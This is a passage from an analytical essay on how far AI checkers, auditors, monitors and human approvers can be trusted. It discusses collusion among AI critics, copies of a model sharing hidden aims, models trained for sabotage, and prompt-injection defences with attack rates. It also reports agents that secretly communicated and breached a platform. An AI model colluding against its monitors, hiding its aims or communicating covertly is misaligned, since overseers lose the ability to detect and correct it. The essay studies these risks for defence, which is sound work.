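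Pairing models from different families had the opposite effect. It reduced the correlation between probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Accuracy matters more than correlation for checkers that make a lot of mistakes, as many of these did. But for checkers as accurate as the three that Hossain and colleagues tested, most of the overlap comes from correlation.

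Strong and weak judges share few errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Suppose a strong judge is wrong 8% of the time and a weak one 34%, which is close to what they measured. By the formula, two strong judges with a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases, while a strong judge and a weak one are both wrong in only 3.6%, so the weak judge is the better second checker by this standard. However, the weak judge disagrees with the strong one in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for two strong judges, and somebody has to settle every disagreement. If the strong judge settles them, the final verdict is always the strong judge's, and the weak judge adds nothing.

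A designer also needs to know which checkers share mistakes, and an average correlation can hide this. Hossain and colleagues show that when a few members of a panel share a weakness, the measured correlation may fall while the panel's verdicts become less reliable. They recommend estimating each judge's accuracy and shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers. A good engineer could write such a set for database scripts in a few days, but hardly anyone knows the right answers for ten-year drug programmes, and whoever supplied them would need much of the broad judgement that the panel was supposed to replace.

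Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without trusted answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both share an error. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is right. The test can therefore catch fewer of a checker's mistakes when the checker is more consistent.

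Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods of training and designing safe models. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. The three cheapest methods, which all fit easily into current training practice, share nearly all of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that a method that fails in different circumstances from the others may be more valuable than a somewhat more reliable one that fails when they do. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement, but the same reasoning applies to choosing a second checker.

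### Collusion

Models can make the same mistake, but they might also collude, meaning they deliberately cooperate to defeat the checks between them. Drexler's four-function design depends on preventing collusion, because its critics and monitors are useless if they collude with the systems they check.

Drexler has worked on the problem for a long time. He recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea that people could get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems by setting them against each other. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder:

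| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the scheme |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions and can see each other's actions | They make single decisions and see little |
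| They all know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He argues that designers have practical reasons to choose most of the conditions on the right anyway. Competing proposals improve quality, and varied critics find more faults. Limited channels reduce unwanted dependencies between parts, and a model that starts fresh on each question gives more stable results.

Yudkowsky objected when Drexler republished the argument in 2022. If twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thought it arrogant to expect that people could stop them. The systems might well find a strategy that no person had thought of. They wouldn't need similar goals, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites, because they could share the gains. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate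 in return. People couldn't join this bargain because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky argued, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many.

A simple model shows where the two of them differ. Suppose *n* critics have all noticed a harmful plan, and any one of them can expose it. A critic gains *r* by exposing the plan and *v* if everyone stays silent and the plan succeeds. If each of the other critics stays silent with probability *s*, independently of the rest, silence pays only if

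*s*^(*n* − 1) × *v* > *r*.

Suppose *v* is ten times *r* and there are five critics. If *s* is 50%, silence is worth about 0.6*r*, so a selfish critic exposes the plan. If *s* is 90%, silence is worth about 6.6*r*, so the critic keeps quiet. At 99%, it would take more than 200 critics to make exposure the better choice. Most of Drexler's conditions lower *s* or increase *n*, and setting critics against proposers raises *r*. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to predict each other so well that *s* is close to 1.

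Drexler answered that nobody should reject a promising approach without something like a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. This is a good reply to people who think collusion is inevitable. But the company with the database needs to know whether its own arrangement is safe, and evidence of that is hard to get because critics would be silent whether they were colluding or had nothing to report. The company could plant harmful plans to see whether the critics expose them, but a critic that recognised the test could expose those plans and stay silent about real ones.

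Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them to prevent disaster when stronger systems arrived a few months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still be excellent at limited tasks in engineering, planning and security testing, and could help people build strong defences first. Like Soares's earlier objection, this part of the dispute is about a race between developers.

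Yudkowsky also thought a safer design would be one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds, though he rated its chances as poor too. AIs that try to catch each other lying have to understand other minds and deception, which he considers among the most dangerous things for an AI to be good at. This objection applies to any design with many checkers, because each one adds another part that has to know how cheating works.

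### Copies of one model

Many current systems run one model in several roles, which meets only some of Drexler's conditions. The designer can still require many critics, give each a veto, restrict what they send to each other and start each task without memories. But the copies have the same history and would share any hidden aim. They have also learned about AI systems and how people test them, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their situation.

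The number of critics matters much less if they are copies. The model above assumes that critics decide independently. If they all reason alike, then when one has a reason to stay silent, the others probably do too, and fifty critics give little more protection than one. Copies may not even need to exchange messages to coordinate, since a proposer can guess what the critic will do by considering what it would do in the critic's place.

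Different instructions make copies of the same model behave differently. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the copy assigned as safety lead often fixed problems that other copies had left alone. This is encouraging for failures caused by neglect, where it is enough to give one copy the job. It is weaker evidence about collusion, because nobody knows whether a new role would override an aim that every copy shares.

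Retraining may not produce enough variety either. Hossain and colleagues compared two versions of a small model that differed only in the random seed used for their extra training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel contributed only about a tenth of an independent vote.

Drexler agrees that copies need special care and says a system should sometimes treat them as a single source of information. He thinks some restrictions still work on them. Copies can't coordinate on anything they learned after training if they have no channel for new information, and they can't time their actions together without a shared clock. An auditor can also return a copy to an earlier state and run it again under different conditions to see whether its answers change.

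These restrictions have to hold in practice, though. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in August that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and attributes most of the activity to one internal model. If the case against collusion assumes that the parts can't communicate, then the software that keeps them separate is a trusted part too.

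### Who briefs the auditors, and who reads their reports

Auditors examine a system or its records and report what they find, while red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses. Either can consist of people, AI systems or both, and a company can hire them as a service. They need to be trustworthy even though they usually have no power over the system they examine, because people act on their reports, and a reassuring report can do a lot of damage if it is wrong.

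The value of a clean report depends on what the team was looking for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new database has a serious security flaw, and a red team would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. But a team told to look for security flaws may never consider whether the move breaks the company's contracts, in which case its clean report leaves the chance of that problem unchanged. Whoever writes the instructions has to think of the contracts, and so supplies some of the broad judgement the company hoped to get from the red team.

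Sometimes the organisation under examination limits what the examiners can cover. METR and Redwood investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended. Nearly all the data came from one week in July, although OpenAI has said that the agents' unsanctioned communication began in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after that week. The investigators took no payment, and Greenblatt praises OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records with the agents' full reasoning. But the report doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate, which is what an outsider deciding whether to trust them would most want to know.

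Red teams may also need dangerous knowledge. Drexler expects that the best security testing will use superintelligent systems to search for military strategies for gaining power and causing destruction, while competing systems look for ways to stop them. He would run these contests inside closed simulations. The red team would have very little authority over the outside world, but its findings would be extremely useful to an attacker. People would therefore have to trust whoever keeps the simulation closed and decides who may read the results.

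Someone also has to judge whether a report reflects what the auditor found. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. An automated auditor alone identified one of the three, while a human researcher working with it identified all three without wrongly flagging either harmless model.

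The automated auditor had found evidence against all three models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the overall report left it out for two of the models, so anyone who read only that report would have trusted two saboteurs. The handoffs that Sun and colleagues studied failed in much the same way, because an agent had noticed the problem but a later summary weakened it.

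The result is encouraging for dividing the work between people and machines, since the automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations and the researcher needed less than two hours to reach the right verdicts. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the ones Anthropic releases. But they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. If a model did hide it, the notes might contain nothing for a researcher to find.

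Anthropic relies on audits of this kind when it argues that its models are safe to use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Their evidence included earlier audits of new Claude models. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

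This adds several layers of checking, but they overlap. Bowman is the first author of the risk report and was also the human researcher in the auditing test. Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, co-wrote the auditing study. This overlap is understandable in a small field, and people who know the audits well are likely to notice weak arguments about them, but they may also share assumptions about what an audit would catch. METR's review is more independent, and METR can find a bad inference in Anthropic's report. To find evidence that an audit's summary left out, it would need access to the underlying conversations and time to read them.

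## Replacing a trusted model with ordinary code and checked proofs

However many models and people check an AI system's work, the protection depends on their judgement. A designer can try to avoid this by letting untrusted models propose any action and having simple code decide which ones take effect. This is the strongest case for removing the need for trust altogether, because if the code stops every harmful action, nobody has to know the models' intentions.

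The gate in the database migration is code of this kind. If it works and can't be bypassed, even a hostile team of workers can't delete a customer record before somebody signs off. Security engineers worked out more than fifty years ago what a gate needs to meet those conditions.

### Three conditions from 1972

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would try to break in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three conditions:

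- It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, adds that "small enough" means small enough to be proved correct. He required proof because friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and because even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown. He also rejected a commercial operating system because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check.

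A language model meets none of these conditions. It receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and, as *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out, doesn't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can therefore tamper with it. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read.

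A model also cannot ensure that the system always consults it. An agent that is supposed to check its own actions may fail to, and a script it wrote can run without consulting it. Code around the model can force the system to consult it, but then the code meets the condition, not the model. As for size, the open model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion learned numbers, and nobody knows how to analyse all the ways the model might respond to a piece of text.

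A model that is nearly always right protects well against accidents but poorly against an attacker who can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* considers a reference monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If the company's workers made ten dangerous mistakes a day, only one would get through every ten days on average. But if each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from their failures and reuse whatever works.

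Shutting a model down after the first caught attempt doesn't help here, because a company can't stop every stranger who might email it an attack. The paper concludes that building provable defences on a base like this is difficult and "perhaps impossible". A 99% check can still be useful as an extra layer behind code that already blocks the worst actions.

### How Trident works

Suppose a manager forwards a caterer's email about a staff event to an employee, who tells an AI agent to handle the requests in the email and pay from the team account. The agent can't plan this job before reading the email. But an attacker may have added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. An ordinary agent reads that line along with the rest and may send the money to the attacker.

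*Trident* (2026), which uses this example, describes an agent made of three language models, none of which both reads the email and decides what to do. Before any of them sees the email, the policy model writes rules for the task. It bases them on the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a root policy that a human administrator wrote for all tasks of this kind. People can't write all the rules in advance because what an agent needs to do depends on the request.

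The root policy might allow payments of up to $5,000 to any of three suppliers on file. The policy model narrows this to a single payment. It writes both a ceiling, which is the most the agent may do in this task without the user's approval, and an initial policy, which is what the agent may do at the start. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that a policy *P* allows, ordinary code then confirms that

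*A*(initial policy) ⊆ *A*(ceiling) ⊆ *A*(root policy).

The planning model now requests the email but receives only a handle, which refers to the text without revealing it. To get information from the email, it sends a form to the data model, which reads the text but has no tools and can't change the rules. The form has fields for whether there is an invoice, which of the three suppliers sent it, the amount due, and a draft reply. The last two come back as handles, so the planning model can pass them on without reading them.

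The planner may read the answers to the first two questions because each comes from a short, fixed list, and none can contain a bank account number or a new instruction. An attacker might still influence which answer comes back, so the monitor, the code that connects the models, tracks how much information the planner receives. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice between three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Every task has a budget *β* for such answers and a budget *σ* for what the planner can infer from whether its requests succeed.

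The planner then looks up the supplier in the company's records. The attacker couldn't have written the account number stored there, so reading it activates a rule allowing one payment to that account. If the planner proposes paying the account in the email, the monitor blocks the payment because that number came from untrusted text. A second payment to the real supplier would be within the root policy but above the ceiling, so the monitor would refer it to the employee.

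Trident has two proven guarantees. Every action the agent takes passes the root policy, however badly the models behave. And if the request, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can produce at most 2^(*β* + *σ*) different courses of action. For example, the two answers about the email allow only 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

The second guarantee is much weaker for longer tasks. In tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even budgets of 19 and 5 bits would allow 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, courses of action. As the designers acknowledge, a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. They also set the budgets too high to run out in the main tests, so the results come from hiding the text, the rules and the user's decisions.

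### Safety and completed tasks

Trident's designers compared it with an undefended agent and several other defences, including CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). In CaMeL, a language model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from that data. Code then blocks any action that depends on the data in a way the policy forbids.

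They used AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks, and their own ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks that nearly all leave part of the plan to the text in which the attack is hidden. With GPT-4.1 as the model and an attack in every run, they found:

| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
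| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Trident's figures are for a user who approves every request. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeds with any of the four models tested. Real users will be somewhere in between. Attacks designed specifically against Trident succeeded at most 10% of the time when the user approved everything.

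CaMeL is safer than Trident by this measure, but it completed only 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, its code blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the action depended on untrusted data. The database migration would cause the same problem, since the right steps depend on what turns up in the old system.

When there is no attack, Trident completes 60.7% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1, while an undefended agent completes about 86%. Trident also costs 10 to 24 cents a run, compared with less than 5 cents without a defence.

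The designers avoided the newest models because developers now train them to resist the attacks in these benchmarks. Even without a defence, the somewhat older Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo, so a company with a frontier model would probably see a smaller improvement in everyday use. But trained resistance is another check that works most of the time, and nobody can prove it will stop the next attack.

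Trident's approach can also protect a team of agents. The designers tested a coordinator that delegates to specialist agents, with one monitor and one set of budgets shared by all of them, so that an attacker doesn't get a fresh budget for each agent. With every request approved, 1.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% against an undefended team. The designers ran this test only once, with one kind of attack.

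### Kairos holds what it can't decide

Kairos, the design by Hempel and colleagues, puts a monitor around the entire agent. The agent runs on a simulated computer, and every change to the user's files and every network request has to pass the monitor outside it. This applies whether the action comes from one of the agent's tools or from a script the agent has just written.

The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. If the details that determine what an action does, such as its destination, come from trusted sources, and the policy allows the data to go there, the monitor releases the action immediately. It blocks actions the policy explicitly forbids and holds the rest until somebody approves them. On AgentDojo, the monitor immediately released 83% of actions when there was no attack.

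Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides do this, so a monitor that had to decide immediately would either block useful work or let some attacks in. Kairos makes the change to a copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send a private key to a stranger, the monitor blocks it, and the attempt is good evidence that the script should be discarded. An "oracle", which can be a person or another language model, decides whether to keep the change before it becomes permanent.

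With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. It completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as the undefended agent (82.7%), while CaMeL completed 38.0% in the same tests. Hempel and colleagues then removed the oracle and had the monitor refuse everything it would have held. Attack success hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell to 42.7%. In these tests, fixed rules were therefore enough to prevent nearly all the attacks that Kairos prevented, but about half of the tasks it completed depended on the oracle's judgement.

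That is encouraging for anyone who wants safety to depend on code, but the tests used simulated tools, so they provide little evidence of how well the isolation works. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing takes effect until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile. But they can only measure how often the monitor releases the right things, and their measurements assume that the agent doesn't disguise where its data came from, which a misaligned agent might do.

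Kairos might not have prevented an accident like the one at PocketOS either. Its policy checks where the details of an action come from and where data is going, not whether the action is wise. If the policy treats the company's cloud host and the names of its storage volumes as trusted, a request to delete the wrong volume may look routine.

### What still needs trust

None of these designs removes every trusted part. Each relies on somebody's rules, on labels that say which data an attacker could have altered, and on some way of handling cases that the rules don't settle:

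| Design | Source of the rules | Source of the labels | Unsettled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Policies that its designers wrote for the tools | Code that tracks data through the program | Blocked |
| Trident | An administrator, then a language model for each task | Tools that declare which of their outputs an attacker can't alter | The user |
| Kairos | The operator | The operator's list of trusted sources | A language model or a person |
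| AgentKernel | The developer and the operator | Code that tags text by its source | A language model, sometimes with a person |

A mistake in the rules can be enough to cause harm. Of 909 attacks against Trident on AgentDojo with gpt-oss-120b, only one succeeded. It asked the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed in any task without approval. The monitor correctly enforced a faulty rule. A mistake in the labels can be just as bad. If a mail server misreports who sent a message, the monitor may treat an attacker's address as trusted.

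*Trident* includes the monitor, the root policy and the software that asks for the user's approval in its trusted computing base, but none of the language models. That list is right for any harm the root policy forbids, but for harms it permits, the failure test adds the policy model. Suppose the root policy lets the agent share files with anyone in the company, because some tasks need that. If the policy model carelessly allows it in this task too, a misled planner could send everyone in the company a list of their colleagues' medical and dietary needs. The designers already assume that an attacker may influence the planner, so one lapse by the policy model would be enough to allow this harm.

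The root policies contributed little in the tests. When the designers replaced them with generic ones that let the agent read anything and required permission for every change, the attack success rate with every request approved rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%. This is good for companies whose administrators don't write careful policies, but it also suggests that most of the protection came from hiding untrusted text and from the rules that a language model wrote for each task.

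The same model also filled all three roles, so if the copy that plans had a hidden aim, the copy that writes the rules would share it. The root policy would still limit the damage they could do.

AgentKernel's trusted base includes language-model checkers that run after its fixed rules. One checks whether incoming text is meant to manipulate the agent, and another checks whether an unclear or high-impact action fits the user's goal. *AgentKernel* doesn't claim that this base is small, and its formal list of trusted components omits the models. It also warns that an attacker who understands the manipulation checker could write text that it fails to detect.

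AgentKernel limits the harm from such mistakes by having the operating system enforce a list of allowed files and network addresses for each tool, so a fooled classifier can let through only what is on the list. But an email tool has to be able to send email, and a list of network addresses can't determine whether a particular message should go to a particular person. The company still has to trust a model's judgement to prevent that kind of harm.

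Even a trusted base without language models is rarely small. The one in *Agent libOS* includes the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system, plus the graphical interface and its dependencies if someone turns that interface on. Trident's monitor is also a Python program and relies on a separate solver to compare policies. Modern operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, so all of these designs fail the size condition that led Anderson to reject a system with a few hundred thousand instructions. Still, an attacker has to find a bug in this code to exploit it, which is usually harder than writing a persuasive email, and bugs normally stay fixed once engineers have fixed them.

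### Accepting a proof from anyone

A reference monitor checks each action as it comes. Trident's rules can take earlier actions into account, for example by counting payments, but they can't be used to predict whether the 2,000 steps of a plan to cure cancer will together cause harm. Ruling out that harm in advance would take an argument about the whole plan, and a proof is an argument that people can accept from a source they don't trust.

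This works because a computer can check a proof, however hard it was to find. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether the author was a person or a language model, or even whether they were malicious.

Trident's designers used Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to find gaps in their proofs and to write the proofs in Lean. Nobody has to trust either model to have reasoned correctly, because Lean would reject an invalid step. But people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means and that it describes the software they run. The Lean proof is about a mathematical model of the monitor. The designers verified selected parts of the real program with another tool and left the rest to future work.

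David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, wants to use proofs to control what AI does in the wider world. In 2022 he proposed his open agency architecture, which shares its name with Drexler's open agency model. People first use AI to help them build a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. They also write a specification of what must not happen. An untrusted AI then looks for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification in that world model. Nobody carries out the plan until a small, trusted checker has verified the proof.

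Because the world is uncertain, such a proof would usually set a limit on the probability of harm:

*P*_model(harm | plan) ≤ *ε*.

This is a statement about the model. If the model's probabilities for the plan are never off by more than *δ*, then in the real world

*P*_world(harm | plan) ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

Suppose the AI proves that the chance of harm under the model is at most one in a million (*ε*). If the model could be off by one percentage point (*δ*), the real chance could be just over 1%, about ten thousand times higher. A better proof can reduce *ε*, but reducing *δ* requires better knowledge of the world.

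For a database migration, *δ* could be very small, because engineers know how databases behave and can test their model on a copy. A world model for a ten-year drug programme would have to predict how a new compound affects the body and how doctors, patients and regulators respond. Nobody has such a model with an error near one in a million, so for now the approach looks much more promising for software than for medicine.

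Dalrymple's design therefore moves trust from the planner to the world model and the specification. I think this is an improvement, because a world model doesn't act. Rival teams can examine it for as long as they like and compare its predictions with what happens. But they need to know about everything the plan might affect, which takes the same broad competence people wanted from the planner. If an AI helped to build the model, they also have to look for errors that would make a harmful plan seem safe.

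The specification might be easier. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a list of constraints people can understand would be enough to prevent catastrophes, so nobody would have to write down everything people value. This is more plausible for dramatic harms than for ordinary ones, many of which are hard to write rules against, even for a task as simple as moving a database.

### Harms that fit into a rule

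The clearest case is the loss of customer records. Let *f* be the conversion from the old database's format to the new one's. The company could program the gate to allow the deletion of the old database only if

for every record *r* in the old database, *f*(*r*) is in the new one.

Ordinary code can check directly whether records have been copied before they are deleted. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the copying script, whether the reviewer understood it or what the orchestrator reported. The company therefore no longer has to trust the script's author, the reviewer, the orchestrator or the employee who approves the deletion to prevent uncopied records from being deleted.

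But somebody has to write *f*, and that person has to know what the old data meant. Suppose the old system stores an unknown date of birth as 1 January 1900. A conversion that copies the date exactly satisfies the rule, but the new system then treats thousands of customers as 126 years old. The only person who knew what that date meant may have left the company.

Preventing leaks is similar. A rule can easily limit where the agents send files. It can also keep customer data in permitted countries, but only after a lawyer has worked out which countries the contracts permit and whether the data includes backups and error logs. Once these people have made their decisions, code can apply them consistently millions of times, and no one can persuade it to make an exception. It will also consistently repeat any mistake in those decisions, such as overlooking the error logs.

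Other harms are hard to rule out with code and proofs. The new supplier may be close to bankruptcy, or its prices may be about to double. The move may be legal but treat some customers unfairly. The company could write a rule for each of these, such as a minimum credit rating for suppliers, but the rule would only approximate the judgement the company needs, since a supplier with a good rating can still be a bad choice.

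A request can also be too vague to write a rule for. If the employee tells an agent to "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate what the employee wants from what an attacker has added, as *Trident* acknowledges. On three tasks like this, between 14% and 28% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when the user approved every request. A more specific request would give the policy model a basis for a rule, but the employee would have to do more of the thinking.

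Finally, these rules apply to actions, but an AI system can do harm with words alone. Trident's guarantees don't cover a misleading summary that leads to no further action by the agent, and Hempel and colleagues also leave out harm that comes only from the agent's reply. A false report that the copy is complete can't lead to the loss of the company's records if the gate checks the copy itself. But if the report wrongly says that the new supplier's contract gives customers the same protection as the old one, no code checks that claim before it reaches the employee who has to decide.

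## The person who approves, and what happens when approval is automated

Trident's code refers unsettled cases to the user, and Kairos can also refer them to a person. In Drexler's four-function design, officials choose the plan, and in the database migration an employee approves the deletion. These people receive whatever the rules and the narrower parts couldn't settle, so nobody can list in advance what they will have to judge. The employee may face a question about contract law one day and one about storage volumes the next. In that sense the approver is the design's trusted general agent. The designer relies on one person to have good intentions, competence across the whole task and the authority to stop it.

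The employee needs enough time and has to know what a complete copy looks like and what the company's contracts allow. If the employee sees only the orchestrator's report, their approval provides no independent check. Direct access to both databases would help more than another hour to read the report.

Economists and lawyers call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more about what it is doing. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the idea to a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear how often the agent should ask for consent. Asking about every product would save the user little work, but if the agent asks only once, the user approves a business they know almost nothing about. Kolt doubts that monitoring, a standard remedy, will work well on agents that act at unprecedented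 speed and scale.

### How many decisions one person faces

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

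If *N* agents each take *a* actions an hour, and a share *q* of those actions needs approval, then

decisions per hour = *N* × *a* × *q*.

Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour. With *q* at 7.2%, one person would face:

| Agents | Decisions per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 72 | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 720 | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 7,200 | half a second |

A person who needs a minute for each decision can supervise about eight agents and do nothing else. A thousand agents would need 120 such people. The real numbers depend heavily on the work and on how tight the sandbox is, but the approval work always grows in proportion to the number of agents. Reading finished code instead of approving each decision doesn't solve the problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warned that agents quickly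 produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee.

### What people do when software keeps asking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

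A better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one of the permission prompts contained a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

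Using both the testers and auto mode would have helped little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted database would not have harmed them, so people may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did best in the comparison. But testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that should worry anyone who relies on approval. In the estimate above, seven agents would produce 50 prompts in an hour.

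Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command. Even so, the company could ask its employee to review the migration plan carefully instead of approving each step. Some decisions would still come up once the work had started.

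Many users get rid of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A system designed to have a person approve its actions may therefore be running on blanket permission that the person gave months earlier.

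Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving each action. This works only when harm develops slowly enough for someone to stop it, and the deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for that.

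### Letting a model approve

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several plans in August. Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, where version control keeps the old versions. A language model then judges the rest. It starts with a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it would block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

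The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A person approving commands doesn't have this protection, because they usually read the agent's explanation first.

OpenAI's reviewer assesses actions at the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same restrictions and approval policy, and only the reviewer changes. Ordinary code therefore still determines which actions need approval, and a second Codex agent decides whether to approve them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer should be separate from the main agent because the main agent's training to finish the job pushes it to treat a boundary as another obstacle.

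The published rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is better:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | 93% or 97% | 86.4% (tester study) | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Not reported | 11% (tester study); 17% (52 real cases); 5.7% (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 0.4% |
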